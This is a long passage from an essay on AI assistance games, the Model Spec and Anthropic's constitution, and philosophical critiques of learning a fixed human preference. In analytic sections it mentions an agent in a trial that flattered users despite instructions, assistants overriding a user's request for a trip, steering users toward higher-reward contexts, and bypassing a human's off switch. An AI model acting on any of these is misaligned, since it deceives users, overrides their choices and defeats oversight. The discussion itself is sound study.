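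The trial does not establish that pressing people for decisions caused their doubts, because it randomly assigned people to the agent or the survey but did not randomize how often the agent pressed them. People who were already wavering probably hesitated more and so drew more questions. The analysis, which covered 107 people, adjusted for how doubtful they had been at the start but could not fully account for doubts that arose during the program. An experiment that varied how often the agent repeated a question would settle this and also test what happens when an assistant asks people for information they do not yet have.

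Nepal and colleagues recommend that designers limit demands for decisions and let people decline to decide. In the standard assistance game, the only downside of asking a question is whatever time or effort the designer has included in the model. If questions can also unsettle people, the assistant has to weigh what it would learn from an answer against the effect of asking on the person.

### What developers ask their models to do

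Developers of large language models have written rules for requests that users may later regret. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 29, 2026 version is meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency.

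The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the gap between what a user asks for and what she would endorse. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, for instance, it can point out that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

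The assistant in an assistance game does treat its prediction that way. In the earlier example of a traveler who names the trip she prefers 60% of the time, the optimal assistant responds to a request for B by booking A. A model that followed the Spec would mention the clash with the wedding and then book B if she still wanted it. It would do so even if it remained fairly sure she was making a mistake, provided the booking broke none of the Spec's firmer rules. Her request has authority regardless of how well it predicts θ, as the autonomy objection to overriding her requires.

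Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should adapt to this history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the current request. If a user's tastes have changed, this favors what she asks for now over a profile based on what she used to like.

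Prompting a user to reflect works best if she has made an error or is missing information. The case of the angry email is harder, because she may sincerely want to send it tonight and sincerely regret it tomorrow. The Spec lets her decide tonight, after a warning. If she has no settled view, the wording of the warning may determine her answer, just as the form of a question determined which bet people seemed to prefer. A model can't avoid this by trying to be neutral, since both "Shall I send it?" and "Would you like to wait until morning?" could influence her answer.

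OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to a company whose models decide what is good for each user.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reported on the current version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond a person's literal request to her deeper goals and long-term well-being, while respecting her right to make decisions about her own life. Anthropic also considers it important whether people who rely on Claude would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who needs a working script may be happy never to learn how to write one, but someone trying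 to learn programming would not want Claude to do all her exercises. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

Both documents are good evidence of what the companies want, and they may affect behavior through training. Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of how it trains Claude, but says Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle. Tests like these can establish whether a model warns someone before sending an angry email. Researchers would have to ask her later to learn whether the warning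 matched what she would have wanted on reflection.

The career trial gives a reason to check transcripts as well as rules. In the larger sample, the agent was instructed to keep its replies to two sentences, and 72% of its replies complied. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. But it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%, and more than half of the participants completed all four activities without being challenged. Nepal and colleagues note that a conversation doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because the user can't see a challenge that the agent didn't make.

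These were instructions in a prompt to an older model, so the figures do not measure how well current models follow the Spec or the constitution. But a rule to help users reflect "when appropriate" is also about manner, which makes it harder to check than a limit on length. Mowshowitz finds a similar weakness in the Spec's new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so give a model little guidance for difficult cases.

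## Philosophical arguments against a single fixed preference

A participant in the career trial who became a nurse would probably come to care about different things than if she had become a banker. Even an experiment that recorded this change could not settle which preferences an assistant should have served while she was still choosing. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a single θ to serve, because a person's choices may change what she values, her past and future preferences may conflict, and her values may not combine into one ranking.

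### Choices that change the chooser

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and love it, but they tell her she can't know what it is like until she is one. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and also changes what she cares about most. Having a first child is transformative in this sense. Tasting durian for the first time is not, because although some people love the fruit, others find it repulsive, and nobody can know her own reaction in advance, tasting it doesn't change what she cares about most.

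Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, reconstruct Paul's argument roughly as follows:

1. Before having a child, a person has no access to how she will value the experience of being a parent.
2. She therefore can't calculate the expected utility of having a child.
3. She therefore can't determine whether she prefers having a child to remaining childless, and decision theory can't guide her choice.

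If this is right, she can't consult her θ, and an assistant can't learn it from her choices.

Richard Pettigrew replies that she can treat the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Suppose 40% of parents who resemble her value parenthood at 2, and 60% value it at 4. The expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so she should have a child if she values a childless life at 3. An assistance game handles an unknown θ in the same way, and an assistant might know about the experiences of far more parents than she does. Paul objects that such averages provide too little information about any one person, and that an authentic choice requires her to imagine her own future. The first objection is a reason for wider uncertainty, which the model allows. The second matters for who should decide, but it doesn't show that the calculation is impossible.

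There is also some evidence against the first premise. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a comparison, co-written by Messerli, in which people mispredicted their future happiness at the same rate whether or not the experience was transformative. The unknown value of an experience also may not affect the decision. In one of their examples, a woman gives a weight of 0.40 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood would feel like. Her partner wants a child and money favors neither side, so having a child scores at least 0.575 and remaining childless at most 0.425, whatever parenthood would feel like.

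This reply covers only what she doesn't know. Paul also describes a contentedly child-free person who learns from all the research that, as a parent, she would value parenthood far more than she values her present life. Suppose she now gives a child-free life 5 and parenthood 1, but as a parent would give a child-free life 2 and parenthood 9. An assistant that knew all four numbers would have no uncertainty left, but it still couldn't tell which pair to use.

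The assistant could assign each pair a probability of one half, so that parenthood wins by 5 to 3.5. That would make sense if one pair were correct and the assistant didn't know which. If neither pair is correct, the one half is a weight someone chose, and no evidence could correct it. Uncertainty over θ therefore captures the durian case and part of the decision about parenthood, but not the part where there is no standard for evaluating the options.

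The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people make such changes gradually rather than in a single leap. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, that prospective parents imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children, so the moment of decision is one step in a longer process. Callard's term for this gradual work of acquiring a value is "aspiration". In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she gives the example of a student in a music appreciation class. The value of classical music can't be the student's whole reason for taking the class, because she doesn't yet see that value. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that appeals to her as she is now but stands in for a better reason she hopes to grasp later.

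An assistant that watched this student yawn through a symphony and then put on pop songs might conclude that she dislikes classical music and cancel the class. A defender of the game can answer that θ should include her existing preference to become a music lover. The assistant would then keep the class, but this answer doesn't specify what would count as success. If θ rewards only the resulting taste, a pill that produced the taste would do as well as the class. But she wants to hear what is good in the music, and she can't yet tell the assistant what that is.

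Some critics doubt that aspiration involves a special kind of reason, since a wish to improve and some trust in experts might explain her enrollment. The assistant faces the same difficulty either way, because an aspirant is trying to change how rewarding an option is for her, while the bandit model of Chan and colleagues assumes that the human is learning how rewarding each arm already is.

### Which self has authority

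Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells the story with the names Pyotr and Anna. Pyotr is a socialist and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he does ask. Anna is in the position of an assistant with conflicting instructions from the same man, and neither instruction is a slip. The general argument is:

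1. An assistant should act on a person's preferences.
2. Her preferences at different times can conflict even if none of them rests on a mistake.
3. No set of preferences has authority just because it is the earliest, the latest or the present one.
4. Therefore "her preferences" do not always identify a single θ.

One reply denies that the underlying preferences have changed. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only its source has changed. This reply works well for her, but it is hard to say what Pyotr wanted both as a socialist and as a landowner.

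Another reply is to reject the third premise and hold that a rational person uses her present preferences. This is simple, but if an assistant serves someone for forty years, that person's present preferences will change many times. If it always follows the current ones, the older Pyotr gets his land back. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed asking which preferences the person would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others, since a new parent, for example, usually prefers having a parent's preferences.

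Pettigrew's own answer is to construct a standard by treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. If Uᵢ(x) is the value that self i gives to outcome x, and αᵢ is that self's weight, the value to use in decisions is

U(x) = Σ αᵢUᵢ(x), where the weights add up to 1.

When the outcome is uncertain, she averages U over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability under her present beliefs. She needs to pool only the values, because her present beliefs should already reflect what she has learned and expects to learn.

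Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values self-direction and would find police work frustrating, but she knows that police officers tend to become more conformist and that she would come to like the work. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2, and her later police self would value it at 18. All her selves on the conservation path value that career at 6. If the later police self has weight α, the police career scores 2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α, which exceeds the conservation career's 6 when α is above one quarter.

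| Weights on past, present and later selves | Police | Conservation | Recommended career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |

Both weightings are defensible. Equal weights treat every period of her life as equally hers. The unequal weights reflect Pettigrew's view, adapted from Parfit, that she may care more about selves who share more of her present memories and values. Even with every number in the example, an assistant would still need someone to choose between the two weightings.

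Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this the main objection. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so the theory gives no guidance until other considerations fix them. Pettigrew's example is Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but will want to keep the money when he retires. If he favors selves whose values are similar to his current ones, he should commit, which seems right. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who would now spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. By the same rule, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the more generous self extra weight, but that requires a moral judgment about the selves. She also doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

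The method also needs a common scale. If all the numbers for Aneri's later police self were halved, that self's rankings would stay the same, but the police career would be worth 9 to that self instead of 18. With equal weights, the career would then score 4.3, and Aneri should choose conservation. Pettigrew argues that comparing the selves of one person is easier than comparing different people, because a later self remembers a good deal about earlier ones. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people often misremember how much they valued an experience.

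Pettigrew also concedes that the verdict can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. In his 2018 draft, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2, but it scores 0 once the description includes whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting scores 1 either way. The example mistakenly gives a total probability of one third to outcomes in which the parent is certain but wrong about Sophie's character. With consistent probabilities, adoption scores 2 under both descriptions. The problem can still arise in other cases, for instance when one self's weight depends on what a later self learns. Pettigrew proposes treating one level of description as privileged, which the designer of an assistant would then also have to choose.

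### Approval after the fact

Weighting selves becomes riskier if the assistant can influence who the later self will be. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child against his firm wishes. He comes to love the child and, on learning what the government did, is glad of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it by their own judgment. The government's manipulation passes this test because it changed the man whose judgment counts. An assistant that asked its user afterward whether she was happy with its influence would have the same problem.

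Pettigrew's preference for selves with similar values offers some protection. Suppose Aneri's later police self values the career at k, and that this self's weight shrinks to 4/k as its values move away from her present ones. The police career then scores

2(1 − 4/k) + k(4/k) = 6 − 8/k,

which stays below 6 however enthusiastic that self becomes. Under real-time reward, by contrast, a large enough increase in later enthusiasm always wins. But the safeguard discounts improvements as well, as Fernanda's case shows.

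The opposite danger is that a person becomes content by wanting less. Pettigrew considers someone in an oppressive society who can either campaign for modest reforms or come to value things as they are. With Aneri's numbers and equal weights, adapting scores 7.3 and campaigning 6. Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and "monstrous" in others. One could give no weight to a self who has come to value oppression, but the utilities alone don't justify doing so.

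Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it to limited options. Jon Elster's standard illustration is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people in lasting poverty or subordination, who may report being satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more. They argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well such a person's life is going, and that one should also ask what she is able to do and be.

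Suppose a woman's family kept her out of school and she no longer wants an education. She asks her assistant for recipes and never for classes. The assistant correctly concludes that she currently places little value on schooling, and more evidence would only make it more confident.

The best defense of the assistance game is that she may think education is still out of reach. The assistant could tell her about a free evening class, and if she enrolled, it would have corrected a false belief. If she understood the offer and declined, Sen and Nussbaum's worry would remain, because an assistant that followed her θ would have no reason to raise the matter again.

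But adaptation can be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love chess has not deceived himself. Elster therefore distinguishes changes that merely happen to a person from those she makes deliberately to shape her character. Strohmaier and Messerli note that Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more broadly. The runner and the woman may look alike to an assistant, since both have stopped asking for something they couldn't have. To treat them differently, it would need the history of each preference and a criterion for which histories discredit one.

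### Values that one reward cannot represent

The remaining argument applies even to someone whose preferences never change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton make it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*:

1. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as freedom, health and honesty.
2. These values sometimes favor different options and have no common measure, so a person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.
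3. A reward function gives each option a number, so it always ranks one option higher or makes them equal.
4. Therefore no single reward function represents all her preferences, and an assistant that maximizes one may steer her toward an option she has not judged to be better.

One example is a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A standard test distinguishes being torn between these options from being indifferent. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the secure country should be enough to make her choose to move. If she is still torn, the options were not equal.

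A critic can reply that the person does have a ranking but finds it hard to discover. The test doesn't rule this out, because someone who is merely unsure would also hesitate after a small improvement to one option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. Laboratory evidence that people construct preferences as they answer questions also favors their view. But they think people are usually willing to trade their values against one another when buying groceries, planning travel or doing homework, and a reward function can then be adequate. The choice between trips A and B would normally be such a case, but emigration would not.

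They conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, which should instead follow norms suited to its social role. A good assistant, on their account, does not presume to know what a person wants, and it accepts that some choices are hard. It understands the values behind her requests and lets those values develop without manipulating her. It also respects other people. If she asked whether to emigrate, it would explain the visa rules and living costs and help her think through the decision, but it would not treat either answer as best. It would still learn her preferences, as information about how to help her.

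Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train chatbots on standards to some extent, because people who rate answers for truthfulness or harmlessness are applying a standard rather than reporting their own wishes as users. Developers could make such standards explicit, have the people affected negotiate them, and train assistants to meet them.

This proposal fits hard choices better than a reward function does, but it is vague about people whose values change. It permits values to change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection or even drift, and anyone deciding what is acceptable faces the same questions about Pyotr and the man whose government made him a father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list of norms and that society will have to decide. Their approach also gives up the single quantity that defines the best policy in the theorems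 about assistance games.

### What a richer θ would cost

A defender of assistance games can accept much of this and enlarge θ so that it assigns values to whole histories instead of single steps. θ could then represent a promise kept over many years, but the assistant could learn much less from what it sees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but without limits on the form of her utility function, she may equally well value that exact sequence and nothing else.

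Defining preferences over whole sequences also greatly increases the number of candidates for θ. Suppose someone picks one of four meals on each of ten days. If θ marks each meal as good or bad, there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. If it marks each ten-day sequence as good or bad, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 candidates. A designer can rule most of them out in advance, but the prior then determines much of what the assistant was supposed to learn by observing the person.

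θ could also depend on context, so that her tastes at work differ from her tastes on holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that adds up reward across contexts has a reason to steer her into the contexts that pay more. If helping with a holiday can earn 8 and helping with a report can earn only 5, it gains by persuading her to plan holidays. Those numbers may have come from separate comparisons, of one holiday with another and one report with another, which say nothing about how much holiday planning she should do.

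They suggest fixing this by having the assistant rank two courses of events only if the same contexts occur at the same times in both. It could then compare two ways of helping with the report, but would have no preference between her writing the report and planning a holiday. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. They also acknowledge that keeping the assistant uncertain about the utility function, as assistance games do, may avoid some of these bad incentives.

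Finally, θ could be incomplete, with a separate score for each value. Suppose staying in the democracy scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, while emigrating scores 3 and 7. If freedom has weight w and security 1 − w, the advantage of staying is

5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5.

In an ordinary assistance game, the assistant would treat w as unknown and try to learn it. It would favor staying if its average estimate were 0.51 and leaving if it were 0.49. If she has no settled w, there is no true value for the assistant to learn.

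An assistant that keeps the two scores separate avoids this error, but it no longer has a single measure of regret. If she emigrates, she loses 5 in freedom and gains 5 in security, and without w these can't be combined into a total. Many policies may then be undominated, as both waiting and acting could be in the off-switch game with two utilities. The assistant therefore needs a further rule for choosing among them. "Leave the decision to her" is an attractive rule, but it does not follow from her scores for freedom and security, so the designer would have to add it as a norm of good assistance, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

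## Reading the reward as what the human would want on reflection

A defender of assistance games can still keep a single fixed θ by having it stand for a person's idealized preferences, meaning what she would want with full information and careful reflection, rather than what she wants now. The woman who is torn between her democracy and a richer, less free country has no settled weight on freedom today, but there may be one she would settle on if she knew what both lives were like and thought the matter through. Her present hesitation and later changes of mind would then be errors about a fixed θ, and "the best pair of policies" would keep its meaning. Carroll and colleagues would call this a choice of privileged reward.

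### Full information and good advice

The idea began as a theory of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one that somebody fully acquainted with both would prefer. Sobel gives the example of a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would benefit him, and a theory based only on his actual desires can't explain why.

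Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by confronting them with the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and seeing which ones survive. Peter Railton noticed that we can't just copy the wants of a fully informed person, because such a person wants no more information, while the rest of us may need it. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad, craves milk because he doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

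Michael Smith's advice model applies the same idea to reasons for action. Smith's example is a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A perfectly rational version of him would shake the winner's hand. But the real player might hit the winner with his racquet if he went near him, so the rational self would advise him to leave the court. An assistant that serves θ on this model gives people what a wiser self would recommend for them as they are, which may be quite different from what the wiser self would do.

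*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the idea as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, so far as the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated target. An assistance game with one human needs only the part of the proposal that extrapolates an individual's volition.

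### Whether Russell already means this

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell explains preferences by imagining two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. The viewer says which life she prefers. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from the book in which machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer". Nobody has seen such films, so this θ is already hypothetical, and it reflects a great deal of information that the living person lacks.

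Russell's definition implies an informed θ, but not a fully reflective one. The viewer in his example is the person with her present temper and prejudices, and nothing in the example improves her reasoning or character. In the same passage, Russell denies wanting to install "a single, idealized value system", but he means a system of his own design for everyone, so the denial doesn't rule out idealizing each person's preferences separately.

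Even the informed θ is hard to reconcile with Russell's comparison of knowing one's reward to telling "cat" from "cut". English speakers have heard both words thousands of times, but the woman deciding whether to emigrate has not lived out either of the lives she is choosing between.

### The price in the model

In the standard game, the human's action depends directly on θ and the history of play. The idealized reading puts a step in between:

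θ → b → a

Here b is what she now believes, including her present view of what she wants, and a is what she does. If she acts only on b, the chance of an action given θ is

P(a | θ) = Σ P(b | θ) × P(a | b), summed over b.

The living human has access to b but not to θ, so the assumption of an informed player fails by definition. She is worse off than the human in Chan and colleagues' bandit problem, who at least received the rewards that θ determined. Here the rewards are those she would assign on reflection, and she may never receive any signal of them.

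The assistant needs both factors on the right. In the trip example, the prior on A is 0.7. Let m be the probability that the traveler's present view matches what she would want on reflection. Suppose each request matches her present view 80% of the time, and that this view doesn't change.

| m | Probability of B after one request for B | Limit once her requests have made it clear that she now favors B |
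|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The assistant learns about her present view from her requests, but once it is sure of that view, it learns nothing more from them. With m at 0.9, it never becomes more than 79% confident of B, however often she asks.

The requests also cannot show what m is. Suppose that the traveler would want B on reflection, and that her present view is right with probability 0.9. She then asks for B with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Now suppose that she would want A, and that her present view is right with probability 0.1. Her view still favors B with probability 0.9, so she asks for B with the same probability, and every longer series of requests is also equally probable in the two cases. If an assistant considers one case more likely than the other, that difference comes from its prior.

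This reading also weakens the incentive to leave the off switch alone. In the main off-switch example, the assistant had reason to wait for the human only if she erred less than 40% of the time. A woman's vetoes might be wrong in 5% of cases by her present preferences but in 45% by what she would want after years of study. If the assistant went by the latter, it would then do better to bypass her.

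### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

One might hope that a richer record of behavior would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, biases included. They then grant the observer perfect knowledge of her policy, so that it can predict what she will do in every situation, and ask which pairs (p, R) would produce that policy. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because for any R there is a planner that turns it into exactly what she does. For a traveler who always asks for B, these pairs all fit:

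| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| B | She asks for what she wants most |
| A | She asks for what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She asks for B whatever she wants |

Without assumptions about the planner, the assistant can't protect itself against a bad guess either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out. For example, if the right trip earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, choosing by coin toss gives an expected loss of one half.

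When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behavior itself. The absurd pairs in the table are close to this minimum because they add only a line or two. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any plausible pair also gives another pair that fits the same behavior, and its program is longer by only about two minus signs. Preferring simpler pairs therefore doesn't distinguish a person who pursues her goals fairly well from one who has the opposite goals and is fairly good at defeating them.

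They also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would accept as reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, how far it shifts what she will pay for wine, and so on for all her biases. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible name. This restriction is mild, since the inventor would already need to know the right pair.

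They conclude that the missing element is a set of "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think her hand will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, guess from his confidence that he holds four tens, and call to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Inspecting her thought process might help, since she would be estimating from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second, but only if the observer knows what the different parts of her mind represent.

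Defining θ as what she would want on reflection is a normative assumption. If designers could say exactly which conditions count as reflection, her full policy would include the answers she would give under those conditions, and an observer who knew the policy could read θ from those answers despite the theorem. But a real assistant sees only a small part of that policy, mostly choices made in a hurry, and has to predict the rest.

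### Inference once the mistakes are specified

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows more clearly how far an assistant can get with good assumptions. Its program observes a simulated person walking through a small town to find a meal. From her route, it infers at the same time what she likes, what she falsely believes and how easily she gives in to temptation.

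They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay. With delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55, so she takes the $100.

Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A model that treats her as noisily rational would attribute this to a taste for donuts or to random error. But another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so if she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone there. The program infers that she prefers the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist donuts when she is near the shop. Beth has similar tastes and knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the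 shop.

In another test, the person bought donuts on two walks and reached the cafe on one, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, whereas a model that didn't include temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% said she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this only weakly supports the program's answer. It is better evidence that people don't simply assume someone values most what she chooses most often.

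Several explanations often fit the same choice. If a noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed, she may have gone that way for noodles without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues found that people also offered such explanations, and that false beliefs and ordinary tastes ranked above temptation for both people and the program when neither had been told what the walker knew. The program assigns a probability to each explanation rather than choosing one.

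None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program's designers decided in advance which mistakes people make. They also decided that what a person values is her utility before discounting. That is reasonable for the smoker they describe, who smokes every day and wishes to quit, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys her donut and never regrets it. The human judgments they used as a standard may share the same assumptions, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard. Their method also does not model how reflection would change a person's values, and the idealized θ for a decision about emigration or parenthood depends mostly on that.

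### Reflection that ends in different places

Even with a perfect model of how people reflect, the assistant would have a single target θ only if reflection always led to the same preferences. Railton reasons in a footnote that people have a fair idea of how small changes in belief would alter someone's desires (Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he knew what it would do), and that a large change in belief is a series of small ones. One could therefore extrapolate to the informed self if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which Railton concedes is "a big 'if'".

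The order can matter. Suppose the woman who may emigrate starts with a weight w of 0.5 on freedom, which makes staying and leaving equal. A dissident's memoir would raise w to 0.7 and a memoir of poverty would lower it to 0.3, but each book affects her only if she is still undecided. By the earlier formula, staying is ahead by 10w − 5, so she ends up favoring staying by 2 points if she reads the dissident first, and leaving by 2 points if she reads about poverty first. Either way, she has read both books and made no factual mistake. Whether real reflection works like this on important questions is an empirical question, but the experiment in which people's first anchor had more effect than their latest one gives some reason to worry that it does.

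David Velleman raised a related objection to Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988). The same fact can be put vividly in different ways, which can move a person differently. "Full information" doesn't specify, for example, whether the ideal patient should have the survival rate in mind or the equivalent mortality rate. She could consider both, but something would still have to determine their order and emphasis.

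Railton says that if the informed self finds several options equally appealing, a person's good is "just pluralistic". That covers ties, but the two readers of the memoirs each have a definite preference, and their preferences conflict. Railton also defines what is good for a person at a given time by facts about her at that time, so idealization removes her errors but doesn't by itself keep θ fixed. A traveler who takes up climbing between March and May may have one θ in March and another in May, both based on full information.

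Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, in which case neither the starting point nor the order would affect the result. Stuart Armstrong regards convergence as a warning sign. In Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argues that if very different minds end up with similar values, the process has discarded most of what they started with. Very simple preferences are easy to make consistent, so a process that rewards consistency may remove things people care about.

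Armstrong would instead build θ from "partial preferences", which a person holds about small imagined situations, such as wanting a particular friend along at the movies. The procedure combines these, following the person's own views about which of her preferences should count. Its default rules always produce an answer, so it avoids indeterminacy partly by stipulation. Armstrong considers gaps in preferences harder to handle than contradictions, because people may have no preference yet about a truly new situation. He advises against moving far into futures where familiar moral categories stop working.

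### An adviser who is a stranger

Connie Rosati objects that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know what this is like for the friends, her informed self must be able to feel their discomfort, and will then want her to be kinder. But if the woman herself lacks that empathy, this advice may matter no more to her than the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would matter to someone who hates it.

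Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. It would have to become one sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathy and another to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness, and a being that could do this might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argued that the approach is unworkable, partly because what some lives are like depends on what the person has not experienced. Someone who remembers living in a dozen modern cities can't find out what a secluded religious life is like for a person who has never known anything else.

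Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is puzzling, not that it is impossible, and that the objections apply only to advisers who know everything. An account based on all that the woman herself is capable of knowing would avoid these objections. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead counts a person's ideals among her motives. This answers the objection only if the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, because then an empathetic adviser is not a stranger to her.

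Despite his 1994 criticism, Sobel still thinks there is a good reason to idealize desires. David Enoch had compared idealizing desires to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch therefore asks why we should improve a person's desires if they determine what is good for her. Sobel answers that information makes a desire respond to what the option is really like. Ice cream testers clear their palates between samples to taste each actual flavor, and they can do this without any idea of which flavor ought to win. This is a good defense of an assistant that corrects Lonnie about milk, but it gives much less support to one that serves the preferences its owner would have if she were more empathetic.

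### When the assistant conducts the reflection

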